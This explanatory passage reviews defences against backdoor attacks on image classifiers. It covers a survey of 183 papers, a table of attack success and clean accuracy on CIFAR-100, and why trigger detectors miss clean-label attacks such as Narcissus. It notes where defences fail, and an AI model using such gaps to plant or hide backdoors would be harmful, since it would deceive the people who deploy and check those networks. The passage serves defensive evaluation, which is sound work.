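Defences that inspect or repair a trained network don't have to detect the attack during training, but their results vary widely. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that about 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence, and only nine reported how stealthy the tested attacks were. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% of the papers included ImageNet.

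In their own experiments, defences often blocked the backdoor only by ruining the classifier. These are averages for CIFAR-100 at two poisoning rates:

| Defence | Attack success, 0.5% poison | Attack success, 20% poison | Clean accuracy, 0.5% poison | Clean accuracy, 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 41.4% | 95.3% | 53.6% | 46.5% |
| NAD | 32.0% | 25.0% | 65.1% | 62.1% |
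| PDB | 34.3% | 20.7% | 64.6% | 60.5% |
| Metasift | 8.3% | 68.3% | 12.6% | 9.1% |
| AIBD | 0.0% | 23.1% | 3.5% | 3.1% |

AIBD stops every attack at the lower poisoning rate, but the resulting classifier has a clean accuracy of 3.5%, compared with about 81% for a network that does little to resist the backdoor. Spectral Signatures, which removes images whose internal representations are outliers, did much worse when more of the images were poisoned. This is contrary to NIST's general rule, perhaps because a fixed setting removes too few images when a fifth of them are poisoned.

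Metasift was nearly useless on CIFAR-100, yet it was the only defence that worked on ImageNet, where it kept attack success at 1% or less and clean accuracy between about 66% and 80%. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings. Careful tuning might improve some of these figures, but an owner who doesn't know whether there is an attack would have trouble tuning them.

Other tools only check whether a network contains a backdoor. Many of them search for a small pattern that pushes every image into one class. Abad and colleagues tested three such detectors on ten poisoned networks. The detectors caught successful BadNets backdoors on several kinds of network but missed successful ones from Narcissus, a clean-label attack. This is likely because, as NIST notes, methods of this kind generally assume a fixed trigger pattern, and newer triggers change with the image. NIST also cites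 a result that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without some further assumption about the attack.
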